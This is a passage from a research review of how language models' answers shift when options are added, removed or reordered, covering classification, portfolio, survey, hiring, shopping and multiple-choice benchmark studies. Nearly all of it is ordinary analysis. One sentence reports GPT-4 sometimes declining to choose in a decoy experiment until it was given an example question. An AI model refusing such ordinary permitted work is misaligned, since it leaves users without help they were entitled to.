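For example, if the true shift is 0.20 nats and each error has a standard deviation of 0.10, ΔL² averages 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.06. Its square root, 0.245, overstates the shift. The squared repeat differences average 0.02 each, so the correction subtracts 0.02 and leaves 0.04, whose square root is 0.20. Because y can be negative for a single message, it has to be averaged before taking the square root, which gives the root-mean-square (RMS) shift. Squaring removes the direction of the shift, which Rajput and colleagues reported separately as an average signed shift.

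### Shifts and switches

The researchers added five kinds of label. Suppose a customer writes that a new card has not come. The correct label is "card arrival", and its strongest rival is "card delivery estimate". The examples in the table are illustrative, but the figures are measured. The two RMS values are for BANKING77 and CLINC150, while the last two columns cover only BANKING77. A positive average shift favours the correct label.

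| Added label C | Example | RMS shift (nats) | Average shift (nats) | Top choice changed | Probability taken by C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From another field | sports | 0.20, 0.23 | +0.05 | 5.6% | 0.1% |
| Random, same set | exchange rate | 0.20, 0.21 | +0.03 | 5.8% | 0.1% |
| Similar to A | card activation | 0.31, 0.26 | +0.01 | 5.3% | 1.0% |
| Similar to B | transfer timing | 0.32, 0.24 | +0.10 | 5.4% | 1.3% |
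| Paraphrase of B | expected card delivery date | 0.52, 0.43 | +0.36 | 14.7% | 10.4% |

The ten shifts ranged from 0.20 to 0.52 nats, or 1.2 to 3 times the run-to-run noise of 0.15–0.17 nats, and all were statistically significant. A shift of 0.20 nats turns even odds into 55 to 45, and one of 0.52 turns them into about 63 to 37. Dilution cannot explain why a label such as "sports" moved the odds even though it took almost no probability itself.

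The direction of the shifts fits the similarity effect. A label resembling B took probability mainly from B and so helped the correct answer, whereas the attraction effect would have helped B. A label resembling A had almost no average effect, but its RMS shift was larger than that of "sports", so it must have helped A on some messages and hurt it on others. The average shifts from similar labels were larger when C came first (for example, 0.18 nats for a label similar to B), so the label's position added to the effect of its content.

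Adding a label changed the odds more often than it changed the top choice. Across all BANKING77 messages, one added label changed Jev's top choice 5–6% of the time, or about 15% when the label was a paraphrase of B, while repeating an identical request changed it 1.0% of the time. These rates are not fully comparable, because a message counted as changed if either of two option orders with the added label gave a different top choice. Two independent 1% chances would produce about 2%, leaving roughly three to four percentage points of the 5–6% for the added label. The 15% may also include moves from B to its paraphrase, which are not switches between the original options.

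Teng and colleagues ran a separate test that controls more closely for noise. They added one irrelevant option at a random place in questions from five collections and counted only switches from one original option to another. Jev 1.13 switched on 3.4% of questions with the added option and on 1.3% when given an identical copy of the request. Noise could therefore account for more than a third of the switches, and some of the rest could occur because the added option changes the positions of the original ones. When they tried ten different options in three places each, at least one changed the answer on 10.9% of questions. Thirty identical copies did the same on 5.1%, so almost half of the apparent vulnerability to a well-chosen option could come from asking thirty times. Mercury Decide, another commercial model, was less noisy, switching on 3.5% of questions with an added option and 0.7%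 with identical copies.

### The clone result

The paraphrase of B is a clone of B, so adding it can distinguish Luce's axiom from elimination by aspects. On the contested messages with a suitable paraphrase, the average probability was 0.656 for A and 0.344 for B before the paraphrase was added. Adding it lowered A to 0.640, whereas Luce's axiom predicts about 0.49. Nearly all of the paraphrase's probability therefore came from B, as elimination by aspects predicts.

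B kept 0.236 and the paraphrase received 0.124, about a third of their combined total, whereas elimination by aspects also predicts that B and a perfect clone will share equally. The log-odds of A over B rose by 0.37 nats, roughly halfway between Luce's prediction of zero and the 0.69 expected from an even split. The log-odds of A against the two versions of B combined fell by 0.11 nats, much closer to the zero change predicted by elimination by aspects than to the fall of 0.69 predicted by Luce.

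Jev therefore treated the paraphrase as a partial substitute for B, possibly because many of the paraphrases, which a language model had drafted, were less natural names for the category than the originals. But the paraphrase scored higher than the original wording on a quarter of the messages, so an option's wording can determine which of two equivalent labels gets the higher score.

### From one added option to 253

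Rajput and colleagues also lengthened the list step by step, keeping A and B in the first two places. The added labels came either from unrelated subjects or from the same set of categories. When those categories ran out, unrelated labels filled the rest of the list. The table gives each list's RMS shift relative to the original pair on 283 contested messages, and accuracies on all 1,000 messages in this experiment.

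| Options on the list | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift, unrelated labels (nats) | 0.26 | 0.39 | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.96 | 1.02 |
| Shift, related labels (nats) | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Accuracy, unrelated labels | 85.2% | 85.3% | 85.2% | 84.7% | 84.0% | 83.0% | 81.4% |
| Accuracy, related labels | 85.5% | 85.6% | 85.6% | 85.5% | 85.9% | 84.9% | 83.9% |

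The shift grew with each doubling of the list and reached about 1 nat at 255 options. A shift that large could move an answer's probability against its rival from 70% to as low as about 46% or as high as about 86%. With unrelated labels, accuracy fell by only four percentage points, presumably because the right answer usually led by enough to stay ahead. The 253 unrelated labels together took less than 7% of the probability, but they shifted the log-odds away from the correct answer by an average of 0.31 nats.

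The effect also occurs outside Jev. In *Rigel-Ladon*, Khan, Tiwari and R (2026) tested Laya, a small open model that, like Jev, returns a probability for each option in a single pass. They kept the correct answer and one rival fixed while adding other options one at a time. In both a released and a retrained version of Laya, the gap between the two answers' raw scores grew in favour of the correct answer by 0.24 to 2.07 nats each time the list doubled in length. The direction Rajput and colleagues found for unrelated labels is therefore not general.

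Laya's reported odds can also change while the underlying scores stay the same. The released version divides its scores by a temperature that depends on the length of the list: 1.91 for two options and 1.00 for six to ten. A score gap of 2 is therefore reported as about 1.05 nats in a list of two and 2 nats in a list of six. Khan and colleagues undid this division before comparing lists. Jev's design is secret, so Rajput and colleagues could only use its reported probabilities, and a similar adjustment might have contributed to the growth they measured. Such an adjustment could not have made "sports" and a paraphrase have different effects, because both produce a list of three. It also could not have reversed the order of A and B.

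### Scoring each option on its own

For comparison, Rajput and colleagues also ran the test on two open models that score options in very different ways. Kev-4B scores each option separately, then rescales the scores to add up to 1. For Qwen3.5-4B-Base, they used a prompt readout, which puts the whole list of options in the prompt and takes the probability of each option's name as a continuation. The accuracies below are for contested messages only.

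| System | Shift from one added option (nats) | Accuracy, two options | Accuracy, 255 options (unrelated labels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kev-4B, options scored separately | 0.01–0.03 | 74.7% | 57.8% |
| Jev 1.13 | 0.20–0.52 | 72.9% | 62.7% |
| Qwen3.5-4B-Base, prompt readout | 0.70–1.10 | 54.9% | 49.7% |

Kev's odds barely moved, as expected when each option's score is independent of the others. As Luce's axiom predicts, adding the paraphrase also lowered the probability Kev gave the correct answer. Jev's results fell between those of the other two models, which suggests that it reads the options together, though this is an inference from its behaviour. The three systems differ in much more than their scoring method. The Qwen readout was also only slightly better than chance with two options, so its large shifts are weak evidence of how a stronger model would respond to the same prompt.

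Kev was slightly more accurate than Jev with two options but less accurate with 255, so its stable odds did not make it more accurate on long lists. When a model scores each label separately, every added label is another one it might overrate, and a good fit for the right label does not lower an irrelevant label's high score.

Jev can score options separately through its yes/no questions. Rajput and colleagues asked whether each label fitted a message, rather than which label fitted it, and chose the label with the highest probability of "yes". Adding labels then changed the ratio between two yes-probabilities by at most 0.02 nats. This works because each question contains only one option and Jev answers the questions in a request independently. In another experiment, adding up to 128 unrelated yes/no questions changed the average probability of A by less than 0.0006.

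However, accuracy was 8.7 percentage points lower than when Jev chose from the list. With 128 options, accuracy was 69% instead of 85%. Ties explain little of this, since accuracy was still lower when every tie counted as correct.

The likely reason is that a yes/no question doesn't show Jev the competing labels. In the example of the missing card, both "card arrival" and "card delivery estimate" are plausible, and Jev might give them yes-probabilities of 0.93 and 0.95. It would then choose the wrong label, however stable the ratio between the two probabilities. When the question lists both labels, Jev can better distinguish a report of a late card from a question about delivery times. The two formats can also produce different probabilities for the same answer. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), which used Jev to judge pairs of answers, reports an average difference of 0.055 between Jev's list and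 yes/no probabilities.

However, training can recover most of the accuracy lost by scoring options separately. Teng and colleagues' model, Prism-1, reads the question once and then each option in its own block of text, with no information passing between blocks. It scores each option by the log-odds of "yes" over "no". Before training, a version of this method was 6 points less accurate than an ordinary list prompt with Gemma and 3 points less accurate with Qwen. After both methods were trained on the same 9,100 questions, Prism-1 was 0.9 points behind with Gemma and level with Qwen. Training probably makes scores comparable across options, which ordinary yes/no answers don't have to be. Prism-1 still trailed by about 4 points on a benchmark that had no training questions of its own.

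Amit (2026) reports a similar result in *Permutation-Robust Decision Modeling with Candidate-Independent Block-Causal Attention*, where a related design made three small models less sensitive to option order while keeping their decisions competitive. Such designs suit lists in which each option can be judged alone. They are a poor fit for "none of the above" options or "which is the odd one out?" questions, where the right answer depends on the other options.

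A compromise is to score the options separately first, then compare only the highest-scoring ones. Huang and colleagues keep at least three candidates and rotate their order so that each takes every position once. This removed all order effects in the two open models they studied in detail. In Jev, it reduced the share of answers that changed after a shuffle from 5.3% to 0.9%. An added option can still change how the model ranks the others in the final comparison, but only if it makes the shortlist.

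### How far the results extend

Rajput and colleagues tested one version of one product on sorting short texts under brief labels. They did not include questions that need a derivation, options with long descriptions, or dominated options of the kind that produce attraction effects in people. They used a language model to check whether the added labels were wrong. They estimate that about 15 plausible answers may have remained among the contested messages, which would slightly exaggerate the effect of similar labels.

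Jev also answers without writing any reasoning, as do Laya and the models of Teng and colleagues. A generative model that works out £54 before it looks for the matching letter may be less likely to change its answer when an option is added, or the added option may affect its working. Song and colleagues included generative models, but they rearranged the options without adding any.

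## Added options in choices with no correct answer

Every message that Jev sorted had a correct label, so when an added label changed the odds, it was possibly because Jev did not know what the message meant. Choices of taste or risk rule out that explanation. Suppose a model must choose between a safe investment and a riskier one with a higher expected return, and the prompt states both figures. A missing fact can't explain a changed answer, because a cautious investor and a bold one can choose differently without either being mistaken. But a cautious investor should stay equally cautious when a third investment that nobody would want is added.

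Without a correct answer, experimenters can't use accuracy to check whether the model has understood the options. They can instead include some pairs in which one option is better in every respect. A model that chooses the worse option in those pairs is probably not reading the numbers.

### Twelve models and a third portfolio

Buchanan and Foster used both kinds of question in a July 2026 study of twelve models. Seven were open-weight, so anyone can read their scores directly, and five were commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In a typical prompt, portfolio A has an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, while portfolio B has an expected return of 12% and a standard deviation of 20%. The standard deviation measures how far the return typically falls from the expected figure, so a higher one means more risk. The prompt ends with "I choose Option", and the model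 has to continue with a single letter, without reasoning first.

The test of IIA adds a portfolio C with a lower return and a higher risk than both A and B, such as 3% with a standard deviation of 25%. A and B both dominate C, so this does not test the attraction effect, which requires a decoy that only one of them dominates. C gives no reason to favor A or B, so a shift toward either counts as a violation. One could object that C is evidence of what returns are normal, as an expensive laptop is evidence of what laptops cost, and the prompt does not rule this out.

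Most of the models also favoured a particular letter or position. To correct for this, Buchanan and Foster asked every question with the options in both orders and averaged the log-odds of A over B, as Rajput and colleagues did with Jev. For example, if A leads B by 1.4 nats when listed first and by 0.6 when listed second, the preference for A is 1.0 nats, and position shifts it by 0.4 in either direction. They corrected prompts with three options in a similar way.

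Let D be the corrected log-odds of A over B in the two-option prompt minus those in the three-option prompt. The index of IIA is

I = 2 / (1 + exp|D|)

The index equals 1 if the odds stay the same and approaches 0 as the shift grows. A shift that doubles or halves the odds (0.69 nats) gives an index of 0.67, and a shift of 2 nats gives 0.24. Each model's score is the average index over many such comparisons.

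### Order and strength of preference

Whenever one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk than another, all twelve models gave it the higher probability, a property called monotonicity. Their preferences were also mostly transitive, meaning that if a model preferred A to B and B to C, it also preferred A to C. This held 86% of the time for Claude 4.5 Haiku and about 96% or more for the other eleven.

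The IIA index, by contrast, ranged from 0.122 for Gemma 4 to 0.920 for Llama 3.1 8B, and was below 0.67 in eight of the twelve models. Buchanan and Foster conclude that a model's order of preference is fairly stable while its strength of preference is not, and that the instability affects choices only when the options are close in value. Their data on position fit this reading. In the open-weight models, position decided the choice in none of 1,260 pairs with a dominant portfolio, in 14% of pairs that traded return against risk, and in 42% of pairs designed to be about equally good.

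However, the tests of order used only two-option prompts. They show that a model ranks pairs consistently, but not that its ranking of a given pair stays the same when a third portfolio is added. The index does not show this either, because it does not reflect whether the log-odds crossed zero. A fall from 3 nats to 1 and a fall from 1 nat to −1 both give 0.24, but the answer switches only in the second case.

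### What the index measures

The index also depends on how sharply a model's probabilities respond to differences in value. Buchanan and Foster estimated this separately by fitting each model's choices to a formula that values a portfolio at

V = μ − βR

where μ is the expected return in per cent, R is the square of the return plus the square of the standard deviation, and β is the model's aversion to risk. The log-odds of A over B are then κ(V_A − V_B), where κ is the model's scale. All twelve models were averse to risk, with values of β that differed by a factor of nearly four.

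Their scales differed far more, from 0.039 for Llama 3.1 8B to 1.482 for Gemma 4. With the risk term held fixed, an extra percentage point of expected return raises an option's value by one unit, which adds about 1.5 nats to its log-odds in Gemma 4 and about 0.04 in Llama.

This makes possible a check that Buchanan and Foster do not carry out: expressing each model's shift in units of value. Solving the index for the shift gives

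|D| = ln(2/I − 1)

or about 2.7 nats for Gemma 4 and 0.16 for Llama. Dividing by the scales gives 2.73 / 1.482 = 1.8 points of return for Gemma 4 and 0.16 / 0.039 = 4.1 for Llama. By this measure Gemma 4 is the more stable of the two, although it has the lowest index of all and Llama has the highest. The table repeats the calculation for every model. Only the index and the scale are published figures.

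| Model | Index | Implied shift (nats) | Scale | Shift in points of return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.122 | 2.73 | 1.482 | 1.8 |
| GPT-4o | 0.301 | 1.73 | 0.381 | 4.5 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.322 | 1.65 | 0.632 | 2.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.327 | 1.63 | 0.249 | 6.6 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.498 | 1.10 | 0.393 | 2.8 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.503 | 1.09 | 0.284 | 3.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.586 | 0.88 | 0.488 | 1.8 |
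| Qwen3 8B | 0.644 | 0.74 | 0.311 | 2.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.763 | 0.48 | 0.162 | 3.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.802 | 0.40 | 1.044 | 0.4 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.824 | 0.36 | 0.098 | 3.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.920 | 0.16 | 0.039 | 4.1 |

Suppose A is better than B by 3 points of return and the added portfolio shifts the odds against A. In Gemma 4, the probability of choosing A over B falls from 99% to 85%, so A remains the preferred answer. In Llama, it falls from 53% to 49%, so Llama switches to B despite having a much better index. Which measure matters more depends on how a program uses the model. Gemma 4's behaviour changes more if the program draws answers at random according to their probabilities, but only Llama's changes if the program always takes the most probable answer.

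The conversion is approximate, because inverting an average index does not give the average shift. If half the comparisons had no shift and half had a shift of 4 nats, the average shift would be 2 nats, but the average index of 0.52 would imply only 1.05. Any error is an underestimate, so the true average shifts may be larger than those in the table. Gemma 4's average shift would have to be about 6.1 nats instead of 2.7 to equal Llama's in points of return. The difference between the two models also holds for two other wordings of the prompt, with shifts of 1.6 and 1.3 points for Gemma 4 and about 10 and 11 for Llama.

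The figures for the OpenAI and Anthropic models are less certain because Buchanan and Foster had to estimate those models' probabilities from repeated answers. If a model's true odds were even and each list were sampled 50 times, chance alone would lower the index to about 0.84.

Sharpness may also explain part of the link that Buchanan and Foster see between IIA and position bias. They measured how equally a model treats two identical portfolios, and they note that models with severe bias, such as Gemma 4, also had some of the lowest IIA scores. Their measure of equal treatment has the same form as the IIA index, so a large scale lowers both. The two published scores are also only weakly correlated across the twelve models (about 0.24), and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite scored zero on equal treatment but 0.802 on IIA.

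Buchanan and Foster trained three copies of Llama 3.1 8B to have the same attitude to risk but scales of 1, 2 and 4. As the scale rose, the index fell from 0.948 to 0.857 and then to 0.496. If the added portfolio had shifted the options' values by the same amount in every copy, quadrupling the scale would have lowered the index only to about 0.80. This suggests that sharper probabilities account for roughly a third of the fall, and that the rest reflects a larger shift in value.

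Training can also make a model more stable. Buchanan and Foster compared another pair of Llama models, both trained to be more cautious about risk. One was trained with a simpler objective, and the other with an objective that also penalized several kinds of inconsistency, including any change in the odds when a dominated portfolio was added. The index was 0.587 with the simpler objective and 0.800 with the penalties. The scale was slightly higher in the model with the penalties, at 0.72 against 0.66, so flatter probabilities cannot explain the improvement.

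### Removing an unpopular survey answer

Opinion survey questions also have no correct answers. The doctoral thesis *Measuring the Machine* (Johnson, 2026) put questions from the World Values Survey to Google models from 2022 and compared the models' probabilities with the answers of people in different countries. The models repeatedly violated IIA when an answer was removed from the list.

Johnson illustrates this with the question "How important is family in your life?" With "not at all important" on the list, a model might give 84% to "very important" and 7% to "not very important". Without it, the figures might be 75% and 15%, even though the removed answer had received very little probability. The odds of "very important" over "not very important" fall from 12 to 5, a shift of 0.88 nats in log-odds, but "very important" remains by far the most likely answer.

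Dilution cannot explain this pattern, because removing an option should raise all the others in proportion. The example also violates regularity, since in the reverse direction, adding an unpopular answer raises the probability of "very important" from 75% to 84%.

The missing answer does have some relevance, however, because the answers form a scale. Without "not at all important", the lowest remaining point has to cover everyone who thinks family unimportant. That could justify a small gain for "not very important", but not one taken from "very important". Johnson's percentages describe what a model might do and are not reported as the result of a particular test, so they are a better guide to the kind of shift than to its usual size.

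### Decoy experiments on earlier models

In *Instructed to Bias*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023) tested language models for the attraction effect by adapting a classic experiment on shoppers. They offered models two frying pans, phones, cars or properties, each with a price and a quality rating, then added a decoy that was dominated by one of them, called the target. For example, a model might choose between a $130 phone rated 40 and a $350 phone rated 60. A $440 phone also rated 60 would be dominated by the $350 phone but not by the $130 phone, which has a lower rating.

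Their bias score is the share of prompts in which the model chose the target with the decoy present, minus the share without it. A positive score violates regularity, so dilution cannot produce one. GPT-4 scored 0.38 when the target was the more expensive product but only 0.05, not significantly different from zero, when it was the cheaper one. (These prompts included an unrelated example question, because GPT-4 sometimes declined to choose without one.)

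The other models were less consistent. Itzhak and colleagues conclude that training models to follow instructions generally strengthens human-like biases, but the evidence for decoys is mixed. Flan-T5, an instruction-trained model, scored 0.20 with cheaper targets and −0.18 with more expensive ones. It chose the more expensive product almost every time even without a decoy, so adding one could hardly make it choose that product more often. When the decoy was even more expensive, the model sometimes chose it, although it was worse value in every respect. An early version of GPT-3 had negative scores because it almost always picked the last option, whatever it was.

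A decoy experiment therefore needs two options that the model chooses about equally often, and such pairs can be hard to construct when the model relies on one attribute. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025), which tested 17 models on shopping decisions, reports that o4 Mini favoured higher-rated products by 81 percentage points. If a model already chooses the target nearly every time, a decoy can do little to increase the target's share.

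Valkanova and Yordanov (2024), in *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, tried to make two job candidates equally qualified by giving them mirror-image experience. One prompt asked GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 to hire a nurse, giving equal weight to clinical decision-making and patient care. The target had 3 years of experience in decision-making and 6 in patient care, and the competitor had 6 and 3. The decoy had 2 and 5, which is worse than the target on both counts but better than the competitor on patient care. They repeated the test for six occupations and averaged the results over every order of the candidates.

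Adding the decoy made GPT-3.5 more likely to choose the target in all six occupations. It did the same for GPT-4 in five, with a larger average effect. The exception was mechanical engineer, where GPT-4 did show an effect when the decoy had the same educational degree as the target. Adding a warning about decoys to the prompt did not remove the bias. Valkanova and Yordanov point out that an applicant could exploit it by submitting a second, weaker CV under another name.

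They also tried decoys in many other positions. GPT-4 showed signs of the compromise effect, favouring the target when the added candidate made it the most balanced of the three. In GPT-3.5, the attraction effect was stronger when the decoy had the same gender as the target, although gender was irrelevant to the job.

Candidates worse than both the target and the competitor had little effect, whereas in the portfolio study such an option often shifted the odds considerably. The two results may be compatible, because Valkanova and Yordanov measured the change in the target's probability, while the portfolio index ignores direction and so counts shifts that would cancel out in an average. The studies also used different models and decisions.

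Newer models have long since replaced the ones used in these experiments, but the findings are still cited as evidence about AI shoppers. For example, *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) presents a market model in which sellers can exploit decoys, and cites the 2023 experiment to show that decoys sway instruction-trained models. That experiment's mixed scores are a weak basis for assuming that decoys sway current models.

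In an October 2026 test of Jev that comes close to a decoy experiment, Rajput and colleagues found a similarity effect rather than an attraction effect. The test used similar labels, but none was clearly worse than another option in the way that a phone with the same quality rating and a higher price is, so the result does not show that Jev would resist a true decoy.

### Larger models and written reasoning

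If instability came from limited ability, larger models should show less of it, and written reasoning should reduce it further. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov, September 2026) tested both ideas on product choices with twelve models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each question offered a standard and a premium version of a product, in both orders. The two versions stayed the same while a sentence about the purchase changed. It described the product as a treat or as an ordinary practical purchase, or gave the source of payment as a gift card or a bank account.

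On average, the models were more than twice as likely to choose the premium version after a cue associated with pleasure as after one associated with practicality. Calling the purchase a treat had the largest effect, raising the share of premium choices by 248% relative to the practical version of the cue. Paying with a gift card had the smallest effect, an increase of 36%. The effects were again stronger when the model had been unsure without a cue.

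Unlike added options, these cues leave the list unchanged, so they cannot test IIA, and they often give information about what the buyer wants. It would be sensible, for example, for a shop assistant to recommend better jam to someone buying a treat. The gift-card cue is closer to an irrelevant change, because the buyer keeps any unspent balance either way.

Cues attached to other products can also change a model's choice. Sun and colleagues placed eight example problems about different products before a question with no cue of its own. The models chose the premium version 49% of the time when all eight examples had practical cues and 74% of the time when all eight had pleasure-related cues. Even this shift might reflect a reasonable guess about the buyer's tastes.

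Larger models were not reliably less sensitive to the cues. Among the Qwen 3 models, the two largest were less sensitive than the two smallest, but the largest Gemma 3 model was about three times as sensitive as the smallest. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash were more sensitive on average than the largest Qwen 3 model. Sun and colleagues suggest that models may be inferring what the user wants, which would explain why some of the most capable models respond most to the cues.

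Sun and colleagues also ran the four Qwen 3 models with and without written reasoning. Reasoning did not reduce the effect on choices in any of them, and the effect grew significantly in the 8B and 14B versions.

The effect of reasoning can also depend on the type of cue. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) studied models that operate apps and websites for a user. In an exploratory analysis of six models, more reasoning weakened the effect of preselected options, mainly in the larger models, but strengthened social influence, mainly in the smaller ones.

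In the portfolio task, Buchanan and Foster tested how reasoning affects position bias, but not how it affects the response to an added portfolio. When four open-weight models explained their reasoning before choosing, the advantage of one position grew in all of them. In Llama 3.1 8B, it rose from 0.17 to 2.63 nats. Part of this increase reflects sharper probabilities, because the model's scale also rose, from 0.039 to 0.182. But when divided by the scale, as before, the advantage still rose from about 4.5 to 14 points of return.

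## Accuracy as the number of options grows

Studies of longer lists usually report a model's accuracy, not how its ranking of the options changes between lists. Accuracy tends to fall as researchers add wrong options, but some of that fall would occur even if the model's preferences never changed.

### Correcting for chance

A model that knows 60% of the answers and guesses evenly on the rest will be right 80% of the time with two options, 70% with four and 60.4% with 100. If k is the share of answers it knows and N is the number of options, its accuracy is

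A = k + (1 − k) / N

Solving for k gives the chance-corrected accuracy:

k = (A − 1/N) / (1 − 1/N)

This is 0 for pure guessing, 1 for a perfect score and negative for anything worse than guessing. In the example it is 60% at every length. Raw scores can mislead even when lists differ by one option. In *SinhalaMMLU* (2025), a set of exam questions in Sinhala, every model scored higher when the researchers cut the options from five to four, but the expected score from guessing also rose, from 20% to 25%.

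The formula corrects only for blind guessing. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) points out that a model can also eliminate options or work backwards from the listed answers. The formula counts answers reached in these ways as knowledge.

### New distractors can expose old errors

Corrected accuracy can also fall without any instability. In the earlier jacket example, a model that miscalculates the price as £52 may choose the correct price, £54, if £52 is not on the list. When £52 is added, the model switches to it and gets the question wrong, but its ranking of the two prices has not changed.

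Longer lists are more likely to contain a wrong option that the model prefers to the right answer. Suppose a model prefers the right answer to any given wrong option 99% of the time, and these comparisons are independent. It will be right 97% of the time with four options but only 37% with 100. Correcting for chance barely changes these figures, because the errors don't come from guessing.

Fixed preferences still limit how fast accuracy can fall. A list of 100 options has 99 wrong ones, which make 33 groups of three. If each option's score is the same in every list, a wrong option that beats the right answer in the long list would also beat it in a list of four containing the right answer and that option's group. So if the wrong options come at random from one pool, the error rate with 100 options can be at most 33 times the error rate with four. A larger increase means something else changed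 the answer, such as the length of the list, the order of the options or noise.

### One hundred Korean sentences

Lee and Son's *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options* (April 2026) tested five models on lists of 4 to 100 Korean sentences. In each list, the model had to find the one sentence with a spelling or spacing error. Lee and Son used the same 30 incorrect sentences throughout and ran 1,000 trials for each of them at each list length, drawing new correct sentences and shuffling the list every time. The easier condition used only simpler correct sentences, while the harder one used the full range. The last column of the table shows, in percentage points, how much more often a model chose one of the first ten positions than the right answer appeared there.

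| Model | Easier: 4, 100 options | Harder: 4, 100 options | Harder, corrected for chance | Excess choices of first ten places (harder, 100 options) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100.0%, 99.0% | 98.8%, 85.7% | 98.4%, 85.6% | 1.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.5%, 98.1% | 97.3%, 71.7% | 96.4%, 71.4% | 2.5 |
| A.X 4.0 | 97.7%, 95.1% | 89.0%, 56.6% | 85.3%, 56.2% | 1.5 |
| HyperCLOVA X Think | 98.9%, 80.0% | 92.6%, 21.2% | 90.1%, 20.4% | 52.6 |
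| EXAONE 4.0 | 99.8%, 71.4% | 81.2%, 14.0% | 74.9%, 13.1% | 31.2 |

(An appendix gives 82.7% instead of 85.7% for Gemini 3 Pro.) In the harder condition, Gemini 3 Pro led EXAONE by 18 percentage points with four options and by 72 with 100. The lower odds of guessing correctly explain little of this increase. If EXAONE's chance-corrected accuracy had stayed at 74.9%, its raw score would have fallen only from 81% to 75%.

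Even so, the drop from 81% to 14% does not by itself show that EXAONE's preferences are unstable. Its error rate with four options was already 19%, and 100 options include 33 times as many wrong answers. Since 33 times 19% is more than 100%, a model with fixed preferences could have lost as much accuracy or more. The smaller drop in the easier condition is better evidence. EXAONE's error rate there was 0.17% with four options, so fixed preferences would allow at most about 5.6% with 100, but the actual rate was 28.6%. Lee and Son do not make this comparison, and no other model clearly exceeded its limit in either condition.

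Position explains at least part of EXAONE's excess errors. In the easier condition with 100 options, its accuracy fell by about 6 points for each tenth of the list that the incorrect sentence moved down.

The thousand trials make each score precise for these 30 sentences, but not for Korean spelling in general. Allowing for differences between sentences, Lee and Son put Gemini 3 Pro's corrected accuracy in the harder condition between 77% and 94%, and EXAONE's between 4% and 23%.

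### Prompt length and the retreat to early positions

Adding options also makes the prompt longer. In the harder condition, prompts averaged about 3,100 tokens with 100 options and 285 with four. To separate the effect of length from that of the number of options, Lee and Son added irrelevant text while keeping the options the same. They used Korean prose about astronomy, an English translation of it, rows of symbols and a meaningless Korean list, placed before or after the question. This lengthened the four-option prompts to between 1,900 and 2,900 tokens, close to the length of an unpadded prompt with 100 options. They report that the pattern of results stayed largely the same.

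Padding the 100-option prompts had little effect on most models, so prompt length alone can't explain most of the fall in accuracy. In the harder condition, whatever the padding text, EXAONE's accuracy changed by no more than 3 points in the worse of the two placements, and the accuracy of the Gemini models and A.X changed by about 5 at most. HyperCLOVA X was an exception. In the easier condition, English prose in the worse placement cut its accuracy by 48 points, while the longer Korean version cut it by only 9, so the content of the padding evidently mattered more than its length.

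The controls rule out length as the main cause, but they don't distinguish between two effects of having more candidates. Adding candidates makes the list more likely to include a sentence that the model wrongly considers incorrect, and it may also change how the model judges the other sentences.

The positions of the answers give some evidence of the second effect. In the harder condition, HyperCLOVA X and EXAONE often defaulted to the first few options, as the last column of the table shows, so some of their errors are order effects. The Gemini models' wrong answers were still spread across the list, which suggests that these models were confusing one sentence with another. A.X slightly favored options near the end.

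Lee and Son describe the early choices as a fallback under uncertainty. But when they divided the harder condition's lists into more and less difficult ones, HyperCLOVA X and EXAONE favoured early positions in both groups. The preference therefore extends beyond the hardest lists, although it was much weaker in the easier condition.

### Medical questions

*CLEAR* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on three sets of medical questions, starting with one wrong option and adding the others one at a time. Average accuracy fell with every addition. The paper reports raw scores, so the table applies the correction to its results for MedQA, a set based on the US medical licensing exam.

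| Model | Raw: 2, 5 options | Corrected: 2, 5 options |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 17 models | 76.6%, 57.4% | 53%, 47% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 51.9%, 24.7% | 4%, 6% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.5%, 38.0% | 33%, 23% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 88.1%, 72.4% | 76%, 66% |
| GPT-5.2 | 95.5%, 90.5% | 91%, 88% |

About two thirds of the average fall in accuracy occurs because a guess is less likely to be correct when there are more options. Gemma 3 1B, the smallest of the Gemma models, was guessing from the start, so its raw accuracy fell by 27 points even though it got no worse at the task.

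The correction also weakens the claim that added distractors affect larger models less. Guo and colleagues base this claim on the second distractor, which lowered MedQA accuracy by 14 points for Qwen 2.5 1.5B but only 7 for the 72B version. After correction, the drop was about 5 points for both. The smaller model lost more raw accuracy because more of its correct answers were lucky guesses.

The remaining fall in accuracy is hard to attribute to instability. The researchers sampled answers at a temperature of 0.7, so dilution alone would lower accuracy. They also did not measure how close each distractor was to the correct answer.

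Another of their experiments gives more direct evidence that an added option changed the choice among the others. They replaced the right answer with "None of the above", then added "I don't know" as an option. With that addition, four small models that wrote out their reasoning chose "None of the above" much less often on two of the question sets, and their rate of wrong diagnoses rose by 10 to 30 percentage points. Dilution can't explain that rise. But "I don't know" came with new instructions on when to reject the list and when to admit uncertainty, so the added option wasn't the only change. Without written reasoning, the same models shifted in the opposite direction.

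### MMLU-Pro and arithmetic

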